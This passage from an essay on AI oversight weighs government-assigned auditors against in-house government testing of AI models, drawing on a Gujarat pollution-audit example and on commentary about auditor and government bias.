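Governments could copy this for AI by charging the companies a fee and deciding which auditor each one gets. This would be harder than in Gujarat, where a second auditor could measure the same chimney. AI auditors have no agreed measure of whether a model is safe, and many people able to judge it have worked for the companies or hope to.

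Government experts could also test the models directly. Horowitz, quoted in Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026), argued that AI companies had good reasons to raise alarms but also "economic incentives to trumpet their capabilities", so the government needed to be able to evaluate the models itself. But a government can be biased too. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the administration's terms for the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Inspectors who answered to officials with those priorities would be in much the same position as the Atomic Energy Commission's safety staff.
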